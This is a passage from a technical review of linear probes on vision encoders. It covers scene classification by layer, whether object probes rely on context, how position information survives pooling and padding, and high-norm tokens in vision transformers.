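Indoor scenes are harder to separate this way. A kitchen and a living room are both enclosed, have straight edges, and can have walls of the same colour. They differ mostly in their objects, such as a refrigerator, stove or sofa. Such categories should become separable only once the network has features for objects or large parts of them. Object probes can also depend on the scene, since a probe for refrigerators may respond to kitchens.

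This would fit the curve for Places205, which rises steeply up to stage 1 and more slowly afterwards. But Goyal and colleagues report only averages over all 205 categories, which can't show whether beaches separate before kitchens. Testing this would require the accuracy for each category at each depth, ideally compared with a probe on GIST.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives some evidence about the order of the cues by tracing the features used to recognise particular objects in CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with their captions. For a wall clock, features in layers 0 and 1 respond to the background, a feature in layer 6 to the numbers, and one in layer 7 to the tick marks. For a mobile phone, a feature in layer 3 responds to its uniform blue colour and one in layer 6 to the keypad. This order fits the idea that colour and background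 are available before parts of objects, but these are selected examples of objects and don't measure how well scenes can be separated.

Even deep layers may depend a good deal on texture. In *Steering Self-Supervised Feature Learning Beyond Local Pixel Statistics*, Jenni, Jin and Favaro (2020) cut photographs into a 4 by 4 grid, shuffled the tiles and used another network to paint over the seams. The resulting images look normal in any small area but not as a whole. A linear classifier on the fifth convolutional layer of a network trained on ImageNet labels could tell them from real photographs only 78% of the time, where chance is 50%. Jenni and colleagues conclude that ImageNet's classes can mostly be recognised from local patterns.

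They then trained a network without labels to detect changes that only show up across a large part of the image, such as rotation and warping. A classifier on its features recognised the shuffled photographs 85% of the time, although the network had never trained on that kind of change. On Places, these features did about as well as features learned from ImageNet's labels. So learning to detect changes in the arrangement of the whole image can be about as useful for scenes as learning from a million object labels, at least in a network of this size.

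### Encoders of 2025 and 2026

Scene probes do much better on recent encoders. *DINOv3* (2025) compares the 7-billion-parameter encoder of that name with its predecessor DINOv2 and with several encoders trained on images paired with text, including SigLIP 2 and the core version of Perception Encoder. The following scores come from probes on the last layer, using only the class token for Places205.

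| Encoder | Trained on | Places205 (%) | SUN397 (%) | VOC2007 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, core | Images and text | 71.3 | 85.2 | 90.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and text | 70.5 | 85.1 | 91.0 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 70.0 | 81.1 | 88.2 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 68.2 | 78.9 | 88.4 |

All four encoders score above the 62.3% that Goyal and colleagues measured on Places205 for a ResNet-50 trained on that dataset's labels. The comparison is loose, because the newer encoders are far larger and received images about twice as wide and high. Their probes were also tuned over 30 combinations of learning rate and weight penalty instead of using a single schedule. Still, these encoders make scene categories more separable without scene labels than the older network did after training on two million of them.

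Training with text seems to help encoders classify scenes, though the size of the advantage depends on the dataset. The two encoders trained with text are about 4 points ahead of DINOv3 on SUN397, but only 0.5 and 1.3 points ahead on Places205. Captions often mention where a picture was taken, which may be one reason text helps. The advantage may be smaller on Places205 because overlapping categories limit how often any classifier can agree with the labels.

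The VOC2007 scores of DINOv3 (88.2%) and the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 (88.0%) may not be comparable, because Goyal and colleagues report mAP, whereas *DINOv3* doesn't clearly state how it scores images with several labels. DINOv3's COCO results don't show that object presence is linearly accessible, because they measure how accurately a detector draws boxes around objects, and that detector has 100 million trained parameters of its own.

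These scores are all for the last layer. For earlier layers, there is much better evidence on objects than on scenes. *DINOv3* tests all 40 layers of the largest model and finds that accuracy rises smoothly with depth on ImageNet and on ObjectNet, a harder set of object photographs. The score for labelling every patch of an ADE20K image with the object or surface it shows also rises smoothly. The layer-by-layer tests don't include a dataset of scene categories.

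Odonnat and colleagues also find that the best place to probe is most often in the final layer, though other layers help more on datasets where probes make more errors. Their 18 datasets include neither Places nor SUN397, and their results don't clearly predict what would happen on Places205. The best encoders still misclassify almost 30% of its images, which would make it fairly difficult by the study's measure, but its photographs are ordinary and some of the errors come from ambiguous labels.

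*Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that the encoder's best general-purpose representations are in its intermediate layers, but in the table above the encoder has the highest Places205 score when probed at its last layer. An earlier layer might do even better on scenes, or the last layer might be best for scenes and an earlier one for other tasks.

In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on combinations of layers from nine vision transformers, three each of CLIP, DINOv2 and models trained with labels. On VOC2007, a probe on the last layer's class token had an average balanced accuracy of 87.8%. Adding the average of the last layer's patch tokens raised this by 1.4 points, and also adding the class tokens and patch averages of all the other layers brought the total gain to only 1.5 points. For these object labels, earlier layers therefore added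 almost nothing that the last layer lacked. The researchers scored only the probe's top answer, so this doesn't test whether a probe can find every object in an image.

Their 20 datasets don't include Places or SUN397 either. The closest is RESISC45, a set of aerial images labeled by scene category. Adding the last layer's patches raised the score there from 90.5% by 1.3 points, and using all layers raised it by 4.5. Earlier layers clearly held information useful for classifying these scenes, but aerial images differ from most of the encoders' training photographs, so the result may not carry over to ground-level photographs of kitchens and beaches.

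## Does an object-presence probe respond to the object or to its surroundings?

An object-presence probe usually responds to both, because objects and their surroundings occur together in the photographs it is trained on. A good score on new photographs from the same collection doesn't show how much the probe relies on each. The 88.0% mAP of the ResNet-50 probe on VOC2007, for example, could come partly from detecting roads and skies rather than cars and aeroplanes.

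### What a kitchen detector scores on microwaves

Suppose half the images in a collection show kitchens. Microwaves appear in 60% of the kitchens and in 2% of the other scenes. A probe has found a perfect signal for "kitchen" and nothing else, and it answers "present" for every kitchen. Out of 1,000 images:

| Scene and answer | Microwave in the image | No microwave |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, probe answers "present" | 300 | 200 |
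| Other scene, probe answers "absent" | 10 | 490 |

The kitchen probe detects kitchens rather than microwaves, but it still correctly predicts whether a microwave is present in 79% of images. Always answering "absent" would be right 69% of the time. The probe correctly labels 300 of the 310 images with a microwave and 490 of the 690 without one, so its balanced accuracy is about 84%. Its average precision is about 0.6, compared with 0.31 for a random ranking.

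The usual controls don't show that this probe is responding to the kitchen rather than the object. Kitchens are harder to recognise from an untrained network's features, so the probe scores higher than the random-weight control. Shuffling the training labels also reduces its score to chance, as it should.

The simplest remedy is to score the probe on kitchens alone. A probe that detects only kitchens would then output "present" for every image and get a balanced accuracy of 50%. Anything above 50% has to come from something that differs between kitchens, but that may not be the microwave. It could be the framing, since a wide shot shows more of the worktop than a close-up of the table, or another appliance such as a dishwasher, which may be more common in kitchens with a microwave.

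Testing the original probe on kitchens shows what that probe responds to, while training a new probe only on kitchens shows whether the layer contains a better signal for the object than "kitchen". The new probe could succeed on the same activations where the original fails, because "kitchen" was the easier signal to find in the mixed collection used to train the original.

### Balanced pairs and single patch tokens

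In *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to pairs of objects. They chose COCO photographs with one primary and one secondary object. In one of their six sets, the primary object is a microwave or an oven and the secondary object is a bottle, a spoon, a knife or a cup. They balanced the set so that every combination is equally common. Recognising a kitchen or a cup then helps very little in telling a microwave from an oven.

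The study trained linear probes on nine frozen encoders and varied where the probes read. The table gives the probes' accuracy, averaged over the six sets, at the last layer of BLIP, an encoder trained with image captions.

| Input to the probe | Primary object (guessing: 50%) | Secondary object (guessing: 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the primary object's patch tokens | 92% | 59% |
| Average of the secondary object's patch tokens | 85% | 81% |
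| One random patch token | 72% | 48% |
| Class token | 91% | 66% |

Probes can predict the primary object from patch tokens on the secondary object with 56% accuracy at the first layer and 85% at a later layer. Some patches on the edge of one object also contain part of the other, but most of the increase probably comes from self-attention, which moves information between patches. So a probe that detects "microwave" from a token on the microwave may still be using information from the rest of the kitchen.

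A convolutional network mixes information across positions more slowly than a vision transformer. Khajuria and colleagues could predict the primary object 72% of the time from one random position in the last layer of a convolutional CLIP encoder, compared with 84% from a random token in a vision transformer trained to classify images.

Linear probes on the class token detect primary objects well and secondary objects clearly less well. In BLIP, on three of the six sets, their accuracy on secondary objects is 96% when the model's own caption mentions the object and 79% when it doesn't. A bottle in the background can therefore be linearly decodable from its own patch tokens but not from the class token.

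### Removing the object

A more direct test is to erase the microwave from a photograph, fill the gap with plausible worktop, and run the edited image through the encoder. If the probe responds to the microwave itself, erasing it should lower the probe's score, while erasing the refrigerator instead should leave the score about the same.

*Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) describes an early method for removing objects from COCO and ADE20K images. It slightly enlarges the object's outline, cuts out everything inside it and uses an inpainting network to fill the hole with background texture. Classification and segmentation models changed their predictions significantly when objects in the surrounding context were removed. The paper tested complete models, but the procedure also works for linear probes.

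When an object is removed from an image to test a probe, what fills the hole can make the result misleading. Blacking out the object creates an image unlike any photograph the encoder was trained on, so *What Do They See?* (2026), a study of driving models, uses photorealistic filling. But *CrimEdit* (2025) points out that ordinary inpainting models often put a new object in the hole. The object's shadow and other visual effects also have to be removed.

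Two controls help separate the effect of an intended change to an image from side effects of the editing process. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) also ran each image through the editing model with an instruction to preserve its content, so that any change in the output came from the editing itself. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) remade all its edited images with a very different inpainting model, and the main findings held.

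If every "absent" image in the training set is edited and the "present" images are not, the probe can learn to recognise editing instead of the object. To prevent this, the training set needs edited images in both classes or in neither.

### Objects in unusual company

Instead of taking the object away, one can look for it where it doesn't belong. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measure how typical a pair of object classes is by normalised pointwise mutual information,

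NPMI(a, b) = log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ] / (−log p(a, b))

where p(a, b) is the share of images that contain both. The value is 0 if the two occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they always occur together and −1 if they never do. Microwaves and kitchens in the example above would score 0.55. In COCO, a toaster and a microwave are a typical pair and a toaster and a car an atypical one.

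For each object class, Gairola and colleagues compared photographs containing at least one object that typically appears with it and no atypical ones with photographs containing at least one atypical object and no typical ones. They tested five families of models, including object detectors, self-supervised encoders and encoders trained with text. All did worse on the photographs with atypical objects, by between 5.4 percentage points (the detector Co-DINO) and 11.0 points (OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP). The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear, and more pretraining data did not narrow it. A model that relied only on the surrounding objects would lose far more than this, so these models seem to use both the object itself and its context.

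In natural photographs, the gap could also reflect the object's size and visibility. A dog beside a frisbee is often the subject of the picture, while a dog in a photograph with a spoon may be half hidden under a table. Gairola and colleagues also generated 5,523 synthetic scenes from planned layouts, to test pairs that never occur together in COCO's training images and to vary the number of objects around the one being tested. They prompted the image generator to show every object in full, which should also reduce differences in visibility, though not necessarily in size. They used detectors to reject scenes with missing or unintended objects, and kept under half of the rendered scenes. Synthetic scenes bring back the problem of artefacts, since an image generator might draw a toaster next to a giraffe less convincingly than one next to a microwave. Gairola and colleagues report that blinded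 user studies ruled this out as the cause of the gaps.

### Masking the background

In *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, Meivar and Avidan (2026) painted everything outside a COCO object grey, ran the image through a frozen encoder and averaged the activations over the object's positions only. They then looked for the most similar object among about 845,000 from unedited photographs and checked whether it belonged to the same class. They repeated this with the full photograph, averaging over the same positions, so any difference between the two results must come from pixels outside the object.

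The table shows five of the ten encoders tested. The last three columns give the share of full-image accuracy that remains after masking, with objects divided into thirds by area.

| Encoder | Full image | Object only | Share kept, small objects | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, largest version | 88.2% | 59.3% | 30% | 67% | 98% |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional, trained with labels) | 68.2% | 45.0% | 24% | 61% | 92% |
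| ViT-L (vision transformer, trained with labels) | 75.1% | 44.2% | 22% | 49% | 90% |
| SigLIP 2, large | 81.2% | 40.7% | 18% | 37% | 84% |
| EVA-02 (trained to fill in masked patches) | 66.3% | 18.5% | 4% | 9% | 54% |

Removing the background hardly affects how well most encoders recognise large objects, but it makes small ones nearly unrecognisable. Without the background, a frisbee matched a cake and a toaster matched a remote control. The convolutional network also loses a third of its accuracy, even though it has no self-attention, because its deep layers use information from much of the image.

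These losses overstate how much the encoders depend on context, because grey is also a background. When a masked object no longer matched its class, its averaged activations had moved closer to those of objects photographed against plain backgrounds. The encoder had mixed the grey into the object's positions, just as it normally mixes in the kitchen. Meivar and Avidan also tried black, blurred and scrambled fills. The ranking of the encoders barely changed, but this doesn't show how much of each loss is due to the fill. They say that they measure the loss from comparing masked objects with unmasked ones, and that an encoder might still represent the isolated object well. A linear probe trained on masked images could do better than one would expect from the table.

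The test uses nearest neighbours rather than a trained linear probe. With a trained classifier, the encoders ranked in a similar order (rank correlation 0.87).

### Driving scenes that differ in one thing

A simulator avoids both the filled hole and the grey background, because it can render the same street twice, once with a pedestrian and once without. Theodoridis and colleagues did this with CARLA, an open driving simulator. They built image sets for four concepts, each in two versions:

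- presence, with either a pedestrian or a traffic barrel ahead, or nothing;
- count, with zero to four pedestrians or zero to four barrels;
- spatial relationship, meaning which of a truck's two blinkers is on, or which side of the road a pedestrian is walking on;
- orientation, meaning whether a pedestrian or a bicycle is heading left or right.

They placed the object at distances of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres, except for the roadside pedestrian, which started at 10 metres. They rendered 500 images for each class and distance. In most sets, 400 of these came from eight virtual towns and were used for training, and 50 came from another town and were used for validation. The remaining 50 were used for testing and came from a town the probe had not seen, so it could not rely on recognising familiar streets.

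Theodoridis and colleagues studied six vision-language models, each with fewer than four billion parameters. Two are training variants of the same model. In each model, a vision encoder turns the image into patch tokens, a small network called the projector converts them into vectors that a language model can process, and the language model answers a question such as "Is there a pedestrian ahead?". The researchers trained linear probes on every block of the encoder and the language model, and on the projector's output. They averaged the patch tokens, standardised the activations and chose the learning rate using the validation images.

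The table below gives the range of probe accuracy across the six models at the shortest distance. In the language model, these probes read only the last token, from which the model produces its answer.

| Concept | Guessing | End of vision encoder | End of language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 50% | 93–100% | 95–100% |
| Barrel present | 50% | 94–99% | 100% |
| Number of pedestrians | 20% | 61–74% | 82–89% |
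| Number of barrels | 20% | 74–95% | 96–98% |
| Which blinker is on | 50% | 53–58% | 89–100% |
| Pedestrian's side of the road | 50% | 63–74% | 98–100% |
| Pedestrian's heading | 50% | 56–71% | 61–67% |
| Bicycle's heading | 50% | 70–86% | 75–87% |

Object presence is at chance in the first layers of the encoder but almost perfectly readable by the middle and late layers for objects up to 20 metres away. The blinker becomes readable only in the middle layers of the language model, where accuracy jumps within a layer or two. Accuracy for the pedestrian's side of the road shows a similar jump, but at short distances the side is already partly readable in the encoder, where the probe on Ovis2.5's best layer gets about 76% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. For both the blinker and the side of the road, probes do much better inside the encoder when they receive separate averages for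 the left and right of the image, which keep some information about position. The pedestrian's heading never becomes satisfactorily readable, even at the end of the language model.

All of this gets worse with distance. The encoder's accuracy on presence is clearly lower between 30 and 50 metres, and the blinkers and headings are largely lost from 20 metres on. At 30 metres, in a 1920 by 1080 image, a pedestrian measures 49 by 92 pixels (0.22% of the image) and a barrel 34 by 43 (0.07%), so either contributes very little to the average over all patch tokens. The language model recovers some of the loss, possibly because it has the question and the encoder doesn't. For a pedestrian at 50 metres, accuracy above chance in one model, Ovis2.5, rises by 32% between the language model's first and last layers. Pedestrians remain easier to detect than barrels at long range, which could be due to their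 size or to how often they appear in training data.

The surroundings are the same in both classes, so they can't explain the high scores on presence. But the "absent" images have nothing where the pedestrian would stand, so a probe that responds to any object on the road would score just as well. Theodoridis and colleagues found that the weights of the pedestrian and barrel probes point in more similar directions than those of probes for different concepts. They interpret this as evidence that the probes learned presence in general, but it would also be consistent with the probes detecting obstacles. Testing a probe on images with a barrel in the pedestrian's place would show whether it can tell the two apart.

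Simulated streets have simpler textures than real ones, so Theodoridis and colleagues also tested the 5-metre probes on real photographs from the nuScenes driving dataset. The presence probes were right on 82% to 98% of 168 photographs, depending on the model. The count probes were right on 62% to 90%, but they were tested on only 52 photographs.

They also checked whether the models use these directions. Adding a probe's weights to the language model's activations, or subtracting them, removed a pedestrian from the model's description in 94% to 100% of valid cases. A case counted as a success if any of the strengths they tried worked. But a model can still answer incorrectly when a probe can read the information from its activations. At 5 metres, InternVL3.5 did no better than chance at identifying which blinker was on, while a probe on its last layer was right 99.9% of the time.

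This study shows what a probe can decode from the layers when the surroundings don't help predict whether the object is present. A probe trained on ordinary photographs can also use the surroundings, such as the street around a pedestrian, so the study doesn't establish what that probe picks up.

### Several objects, and how many

Probes identify two different objects in one photograph less accurately together than separately. Khajuria and colleagues also trained probes to name the exact combination of primary and secondary object from eight options, where chance is 12.5%. Probes on BLIP's class token reached 62%. This is close to the 60% expected if errors on the two objects were independent (0.91 × 0.66), so naming the combination seems to add little difficulty beyond identifying each object. Probes on the encoder trained only to classify images, which usually have one label each, reached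 49%.

The driving study shows that the number of objects is harder to decode than their presence, and harder for pedestrians than for barrels. The barrels stand in a neat row, while pedestrians can overlap. A probe could predict the count well from the area the objects cover, even if the network doesn't compute number. Four barrels cover about four times the area of one, so they contribute about four times as much to the average of the patch tokens. Testing this would require images in which a few large barrels cover as much area as many small ones.

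Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, looked for a more abstract kind of number in the final activations of 46 encoders. They used images of dots, raised fingers, rendered shapes such as spheres, and handwritten digits. Within each of these four kinds, they matched images of "two" with the most similar images of "three" and averaged the differences between their activations to get a direction from two to three. They then checked whether other differences align with this direction more than differences between random images do.

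The direction was consistent within one kind of image in every encoder, but it carried over between kinds in only 46.9% of cases. In a vision transformer trained with labels, 8 of the 12 transfers were no better than random, and the other four had cosine similarities of at most 0.05, where 1 means the same direction. In CLIP, all 12 transfers were better than random, though often weak. In SigLIP, the direction for dots agreed much better with the one for spheres (0.54) than with the one for digits (0.17), which makes sense because a handwritten 3 doesn't show three objects. A probe that distinguishes two from three in one kind of picture may therefore be useless on another.

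### When context is good evidence

Arguably, a probe is right to use the kitchen as evidence of a microwave. Suppose a photograph shows a small blurred box, and such a box is four times as likely to appear when there is a microwave as when there isn't. In a kitchen, the box raises the probability of a microwave from 60% to 86%. In any other scene, it raises the probability from 2% to only about 8%. A classifier that ignored the scene would make avoidable mistakes in both kitchens and other scenes.

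*Seeing What Is Not There* (2017) calls it well accepted that context helps recognition, and uses context to work out where an object is missing. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025) trains a model to predict from a scene alone which of COCO's 80 object classes belongs in it. The model clearly outperformed a baseline that ranks classes by how often they occur with the other objects in the scene, so a scene holds more useful evidence than a list of the objects in it. Context also helps most when the object itself provides the least information, as with the small objects in Meivar and Avidan's results.

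This defence is enough to support the claim that a layer can be used to predict which photographs contain microwaves, as long as the new photographs come from the same kind of collection. Searching a photo library requires no more than that. The defence doesn't establish that the layer represents microwaves, or that the probe will keep working where objects and scenes combine differently. The kitchen probe from the beginning of this section would still predict a microwave if someone took it out of the kitchen, and would predict none in a warehouse full of them.

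## Can a probe tell where things are in the image?

A probe that reads a grid of activations cell by cell can often locate an object. A probe that receives only the average over all cells should be unable to do this if the network processes every part of the image the same way. Real networks don't quite do this, so some information about position remains in the average.

### What averaging erases

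Suppose one channel on the final 7 by 7 grid of a ResNet-50 responds only to bottles, and a photograph contains one bottle. The cell at the bottle's position has the value 1, and the other 48 cells are 0. Write F(i, j) for the value in row i and column j. A linear readout can weight each cell by its column number:

Σ j · F(i, j), summed over all rows i and columns j

When the bottle is in column 5, the only nonzero term is 5 · 1, so the readout returns 5. When the bottle is in column 2, it returns 2. The channel's average is 1/49 in both cases, so nothing computed from the average can distinguish the two positions.

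The readout is exact only because there is one bottle and its cell always has the value 1. A more conspicuous bottle that produces a 2 in column 3 gives a readout of 6 instead of 3, and two bottles in columns 2 and 5 give 7. Dividing by the sum of the channel would correct the first error, but a linear probe can't divide one activation by another. Position probes therefore work best on images with a single object of interest, or on coarse questions such as whether there is a bottle in the left half.

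Averaging erases the position of any other pattern in the same way. Suppose that moving the contents of the photograph down by a cells and right by b cells only shifts the grid, so that the new values are F′(i, j) = F(i − a, j − b), and that nothing except zeros crosses the grid's edge. Then

(1/49) Σ F′(i, j) = (1/49) Σ F(i − a, j − b) = (1/49) Σ F(i, j)

because the sums contain the same numbers in a different order. Every channel keeps its average, so the pooled vector x stays the same, and so does w · x + b for any choice of weights. A nonlinear probe would fail too. Researchers call such a grid shift-equivariant, because it moves with the image, and the pooled vector shift-invariant.

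Some probes use a compromise between the full grid and a single average. Theodoridis and colleagues tried separate left and right averages on driving scenes, which keep only a coarse distinction between left and right. Goyal and colleagues kept a 2 by 2 grid after stage 4, which also separates top from bottom.

A probe can predict an object's height in the image better than chance even from a perfectly shift-invariant vector. Clocks hang high on walls and rugs lie on floors, so identifying the object is enough. A fair test puts the same object in different places in the image.

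### How padding reveals position

Real convolutional networks meet the condition only roughly. One cell of ResNet-50's last grid corresponds to 32 pixels of a 224-pixel image, so a shift of 10 pixels changes the values in the cells instead of moving them to other cells. Shifting a photograph also pushes part of it out of the frame and brings something else in. Padding is the best-studied reason that networks don't meet the condition exactly.

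A filter three cells wide has no left neighbour to read at the left edge of the grid. Most networks fill the gap with zeros, which keeps the grid from shrinking at every layer. If a row of seven cells all contain 1, and a filter adds each cell to its two neighbours, the first layer gives 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2. A second identical layer gives 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5. The input was uniform, but two cells at each end now differ from the middle, and each further layer extends the difference one cell inward. The two ends match here because the filter weights both neighbours equally, but a filter that weights its left neighbour more heavily than its right would give them different values.

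In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested how well a simple readout can recover position from such networks. They froze two networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet-152 and the older VGG-16, and resized the feature grids from five depths to 28 by 28. They then trained a single 3 by 3 convolution, which is a linear map, to produce the same target for every photograph, a ramp that rises steadily from the left edge to the right. Because the target doesn't depend on what the photograph shows, only information about position can help predict it. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and true ramps, where 1 means their orders match exactly.

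| What the readout receives | Photographs | Completely black image |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The readout recovers almost nothing from the pixels, but it works on the frozen networks even when the image contains nothing to recognise. Part of the information is spread over neighbouring cells. On VGG-16, a readout that uses one cell at a time, the closest equivalent of a probe on a single position, reaches only 0.54, while one that uses 7 by 7 cells reaches 0.83.

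When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from VGG-16, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.38. Some of that drop may have occurred because the network had learned its weights with padding and now received unfamiliar inputs at every layer. Adding padding to the readout that sees only pixels avoids this problem because no trained network is involved. One ring of zeros raised that readout's correlation from 0.01 to 0.27, and two rings raised it to 0.40. A larger follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), concludes that networks without padding don't encode position.

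Reading position from a padded network is therefore weak evidence that training taught it anything about position. The comparison with pixels doesn't show that training did so, because padding affects an untrained network too. Kutluozen and colleagues could also recover much of the variance in object positions from DINOv3, a vision transformer, with random weights. Training does have some effect. When Islam and colleagues trained VGG-16 to outline objects instead of naming them, the correlation on photographs rose from 0.74 to 0.98.

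### Does recognition discard position?

Position becomes easier to read in deeper layers of VGG-16, even though a network that names objects should give the same answer wherever the object is. When the readout receives features from one block at a time, its correlation with the horizontal ramp rises from 0.10 after the first block to 0.34, 0.47, 0.61 and 0.66 after the next four. The deeper blocks have more channels, but this doesn't explain the whole rise, because the fourth and fifth have the same number and the correlation is still higher after the fifth.

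Neuroscientists had found a similar pattern in macaque monkeys in 2016. The ventral visual stream, a series of brain areas that supports object recognition, was long thought to gradually discard position, size and pose. The researchers showed the monkeys 5,760 images of 64 three-dimensional objects, including boats, chairs, faces and fruits. Each image showed an object at a random position, size and rotation on an unrelated photograph, so the background revealed nothing about the category. The researchers then fitted linear classifiers and regressors to the responses of neurons in two areas of the stream, V4 and the later inferior temporal cortex.

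The later area was better for every property they measured, including position. They found the same pattern in an artificial network trained only to categorise photographs, where the top hidden layer gave the best linear readout for every task, including position, size and pose.

These results are about the position of an object, while the ramp is about a cell's own place in the grid, which the cell can carry information about even when the image is black. Finding a chair in a cluttered photograph requires separating it from the background, and a weighted sum of pixels can't do that. An object's position could therefore become easier to read in deeper layers for the same reason as its category, because those layers have features that respond to the object and not to the background.

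### What survives in the pooled channels

Padding also explains how information about position can survive averaging. If a filter combines a bottle detector with the traces that padding leaves near the left border, its channel responds only to bottles near that border. The channel's average is high when the bottle is on the left and low otherwise, so the pooled vector contains information about the bottle's position.

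Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, first showed that a network can learn to use such a code. They put small photographs in one cell of an otherwise black canvas and trained ResNet-18 to identify the cell from pooled channels alone. It was right every time, even on a 7 by 7 grid. When they trained it with the channels shuffled at random after pooling, accuracy on that grid dropped to 21%, whereas accuracy at identifying the object fell only from 82% to 70%. They conclude that position depends on which channel is active and that object identity depends on this much less. They trained these networks specifically for the task, so the result shows what pooling allows, not what ordinary encoders do.

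Their test on frozen networks is closer to a normal probe. They passed the same canvases through a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, applied a linear map to each cell of the last grid and averaged the results. Averaging before applying the linear map would give the same numbers, so this is a linear probe on pooled channels. The probe could still decode the picture's location, both from this network and from one trained on segmentation (labelling every pixel). However, a small picture on a black canvas is easy to locate, and a bottle in a photograph of a kitchen would be much harder.

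Islam and colleagues also tested whether a segmentation network depends on these channels. They set to zero the pooled channels that change most when a street photograph is mirrored. They measured performance by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, this divides the number of pixels where both the predicted and true labels are that class by the number where at least one of them is, and the results are then averaged over classes. With no channels set to zero, the network scored 74.0%.

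| Channels set to zero, out of 2,048 | Most sensitive to mirroring | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71.9% | 73.4% |
| 500 | 64.7% | 70.5% |

Mirroring an image can change a channel's response for reasons unrelated to position, since a filter for left-leaning edges responds differently when those edges lean right. The researchers therefore repeated the ranking with mirrored filters and found a similar pattern.

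### Position in patch tokens

A vision transformer adds a position embedding to each patch embedding, but averaging the resulting tokens before the first layer would still erase where an object is. The average token is the average patch embedding, which doesn't change when patches swap places, plus the average position embedding, which is the same for every image. Only later layers, which combine content and position nonlinearly, can produce a feature such as "bottle on the left" that remains after averaging.

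Self-attention can use the embeddings to determine how things are arranged. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues compared vision transformers trained in six ways and found that all six had attention heads that always attend to the neighbouring patch on one particular side, such as the patch directly above.

How closely a patch token stays tied to its own patch depends on how the encoder was trained to produce its answer. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared single tokens in the last layer with image patches at every location, using a measure of how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same images. In a transformer trained with a class token, tokens away from the edge were most similar to the patch at their own location, while tokens at the edge also resembled other edge patches. This link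 to location was much weaker in ResNet and in a transformer trained to classify from the average of its patch tokens.

They then trained linear probes to predict the ImageNet class of the whole image from one position at a time, with ten training images per class. In the last layer of the class-token model, these probes were right only about 6% to 10% of the time, depending on the position. In the model trained with averaging, they were right about 57% to 58% of the time, so accuracy barely depended on the position. In ResNet-50, which also uses averaging, they were right between 44% and 52% of the time.

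The difference makes sense given the training. When a model classifies from a class token, the patch tokens in the last layer don't feed into the answer directly, so they can retain information about their own patches. When the model averages the tokens instead, each one contributes to the answer, so training pushes all of them towards a summary of the whole image. These probes measure how much information a token contains about the image but don't predict the token's position, so the evidence for location comes from the similarity comparison.

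Training a model with a class token doesn't guarantee that its patch tokens stay local, though. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) applied a transformer's class-token classifier to single patch tokens, without further training. Its average accuracy was 75.75%. The paper concludes that the last layer mixes the tokens until they all contain roughly the same information. The small training sets of Raghu and colleagues can't fully explain the disagreement, because ten images per class were enough to reach 57% on the averaged model. A more likely reason is that the two class-token models were trained differently. It is therefore safer for a study of layout to probe the second-to-last layer as well as the last.

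### Patch tokens that lose their place

In large vision transformers, a few patch tokens no longer represent their patches. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that about 2% of the patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 model have a norm (the length of the activation vector) roughly ten times that of the others. Most of these tokens come from patches that closely resemble their neighbours, such as a stretch of blank wall. Their norms diverge from the rest at around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. Only the three largest of the six model sizes had such tokens.

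*Vision Transformers Need Registers* describes a linear probe trained to predict a token's position in the grid. The probe was exactly right for 41.7% of normal tokens but only 22.8% of high-norm ones, and its average distance from the true position was 0.79 for normal tokens and 5.09 for high-norm ones. Pixel reconstruction was also less accurate from high-norm tokens. If the same probe was fitted to all tokens, the normal ones would have determined its weights almost entirely, which could exaggerate the gap.

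High-norm tokens contain more information about the image as a whole than other tokens do. In the following results, a linear probe classified each image from a single token.

| Labels | Normal patch token | High-norm patch token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places205 scenes | 53.1% | 55.1% | 66.4% |
| SUN scenes | 37.7% | 78.5% | 78.6% |
| VOC objects | 70.8% | 89.7% | 89.1% |
| ImageNet classes | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

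The gain varies widely by dataset. On SUN and VOC, a token from a background patch is as good as the class token, while on Places205 and ImageNet it is only slightly better than a token from any other patch. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the network finds patches with redundant content and reuses their tokens to store and process information about the whole image.

Training the network with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and are discarded at the end eliminated the high-norm patch tokens. One register was enough, but the results below use four. The benefit for layout varied. A linear probe that labels each patch of ADE20K images improved from 46.6% to 47.9% mIoU with DINOv2, but by only 0.1 to 0.2 points with two other encoders. The effect was much larger for LOST, a method that locates objects without labels and works poorly on uneven patch features. Its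 score on VOC2007 rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 but fell slightly with OpenCLIP.

Existing encoders don't have to be retrained. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) adds registers to a trained network when it processes an image and reports results comparable to those of networks trained with them. Anyone who probes patch tokens for layout should still check their norms first, since a few bad tokens in patches of wall can make the whole layer seem to have failed.

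### Labelling every patch

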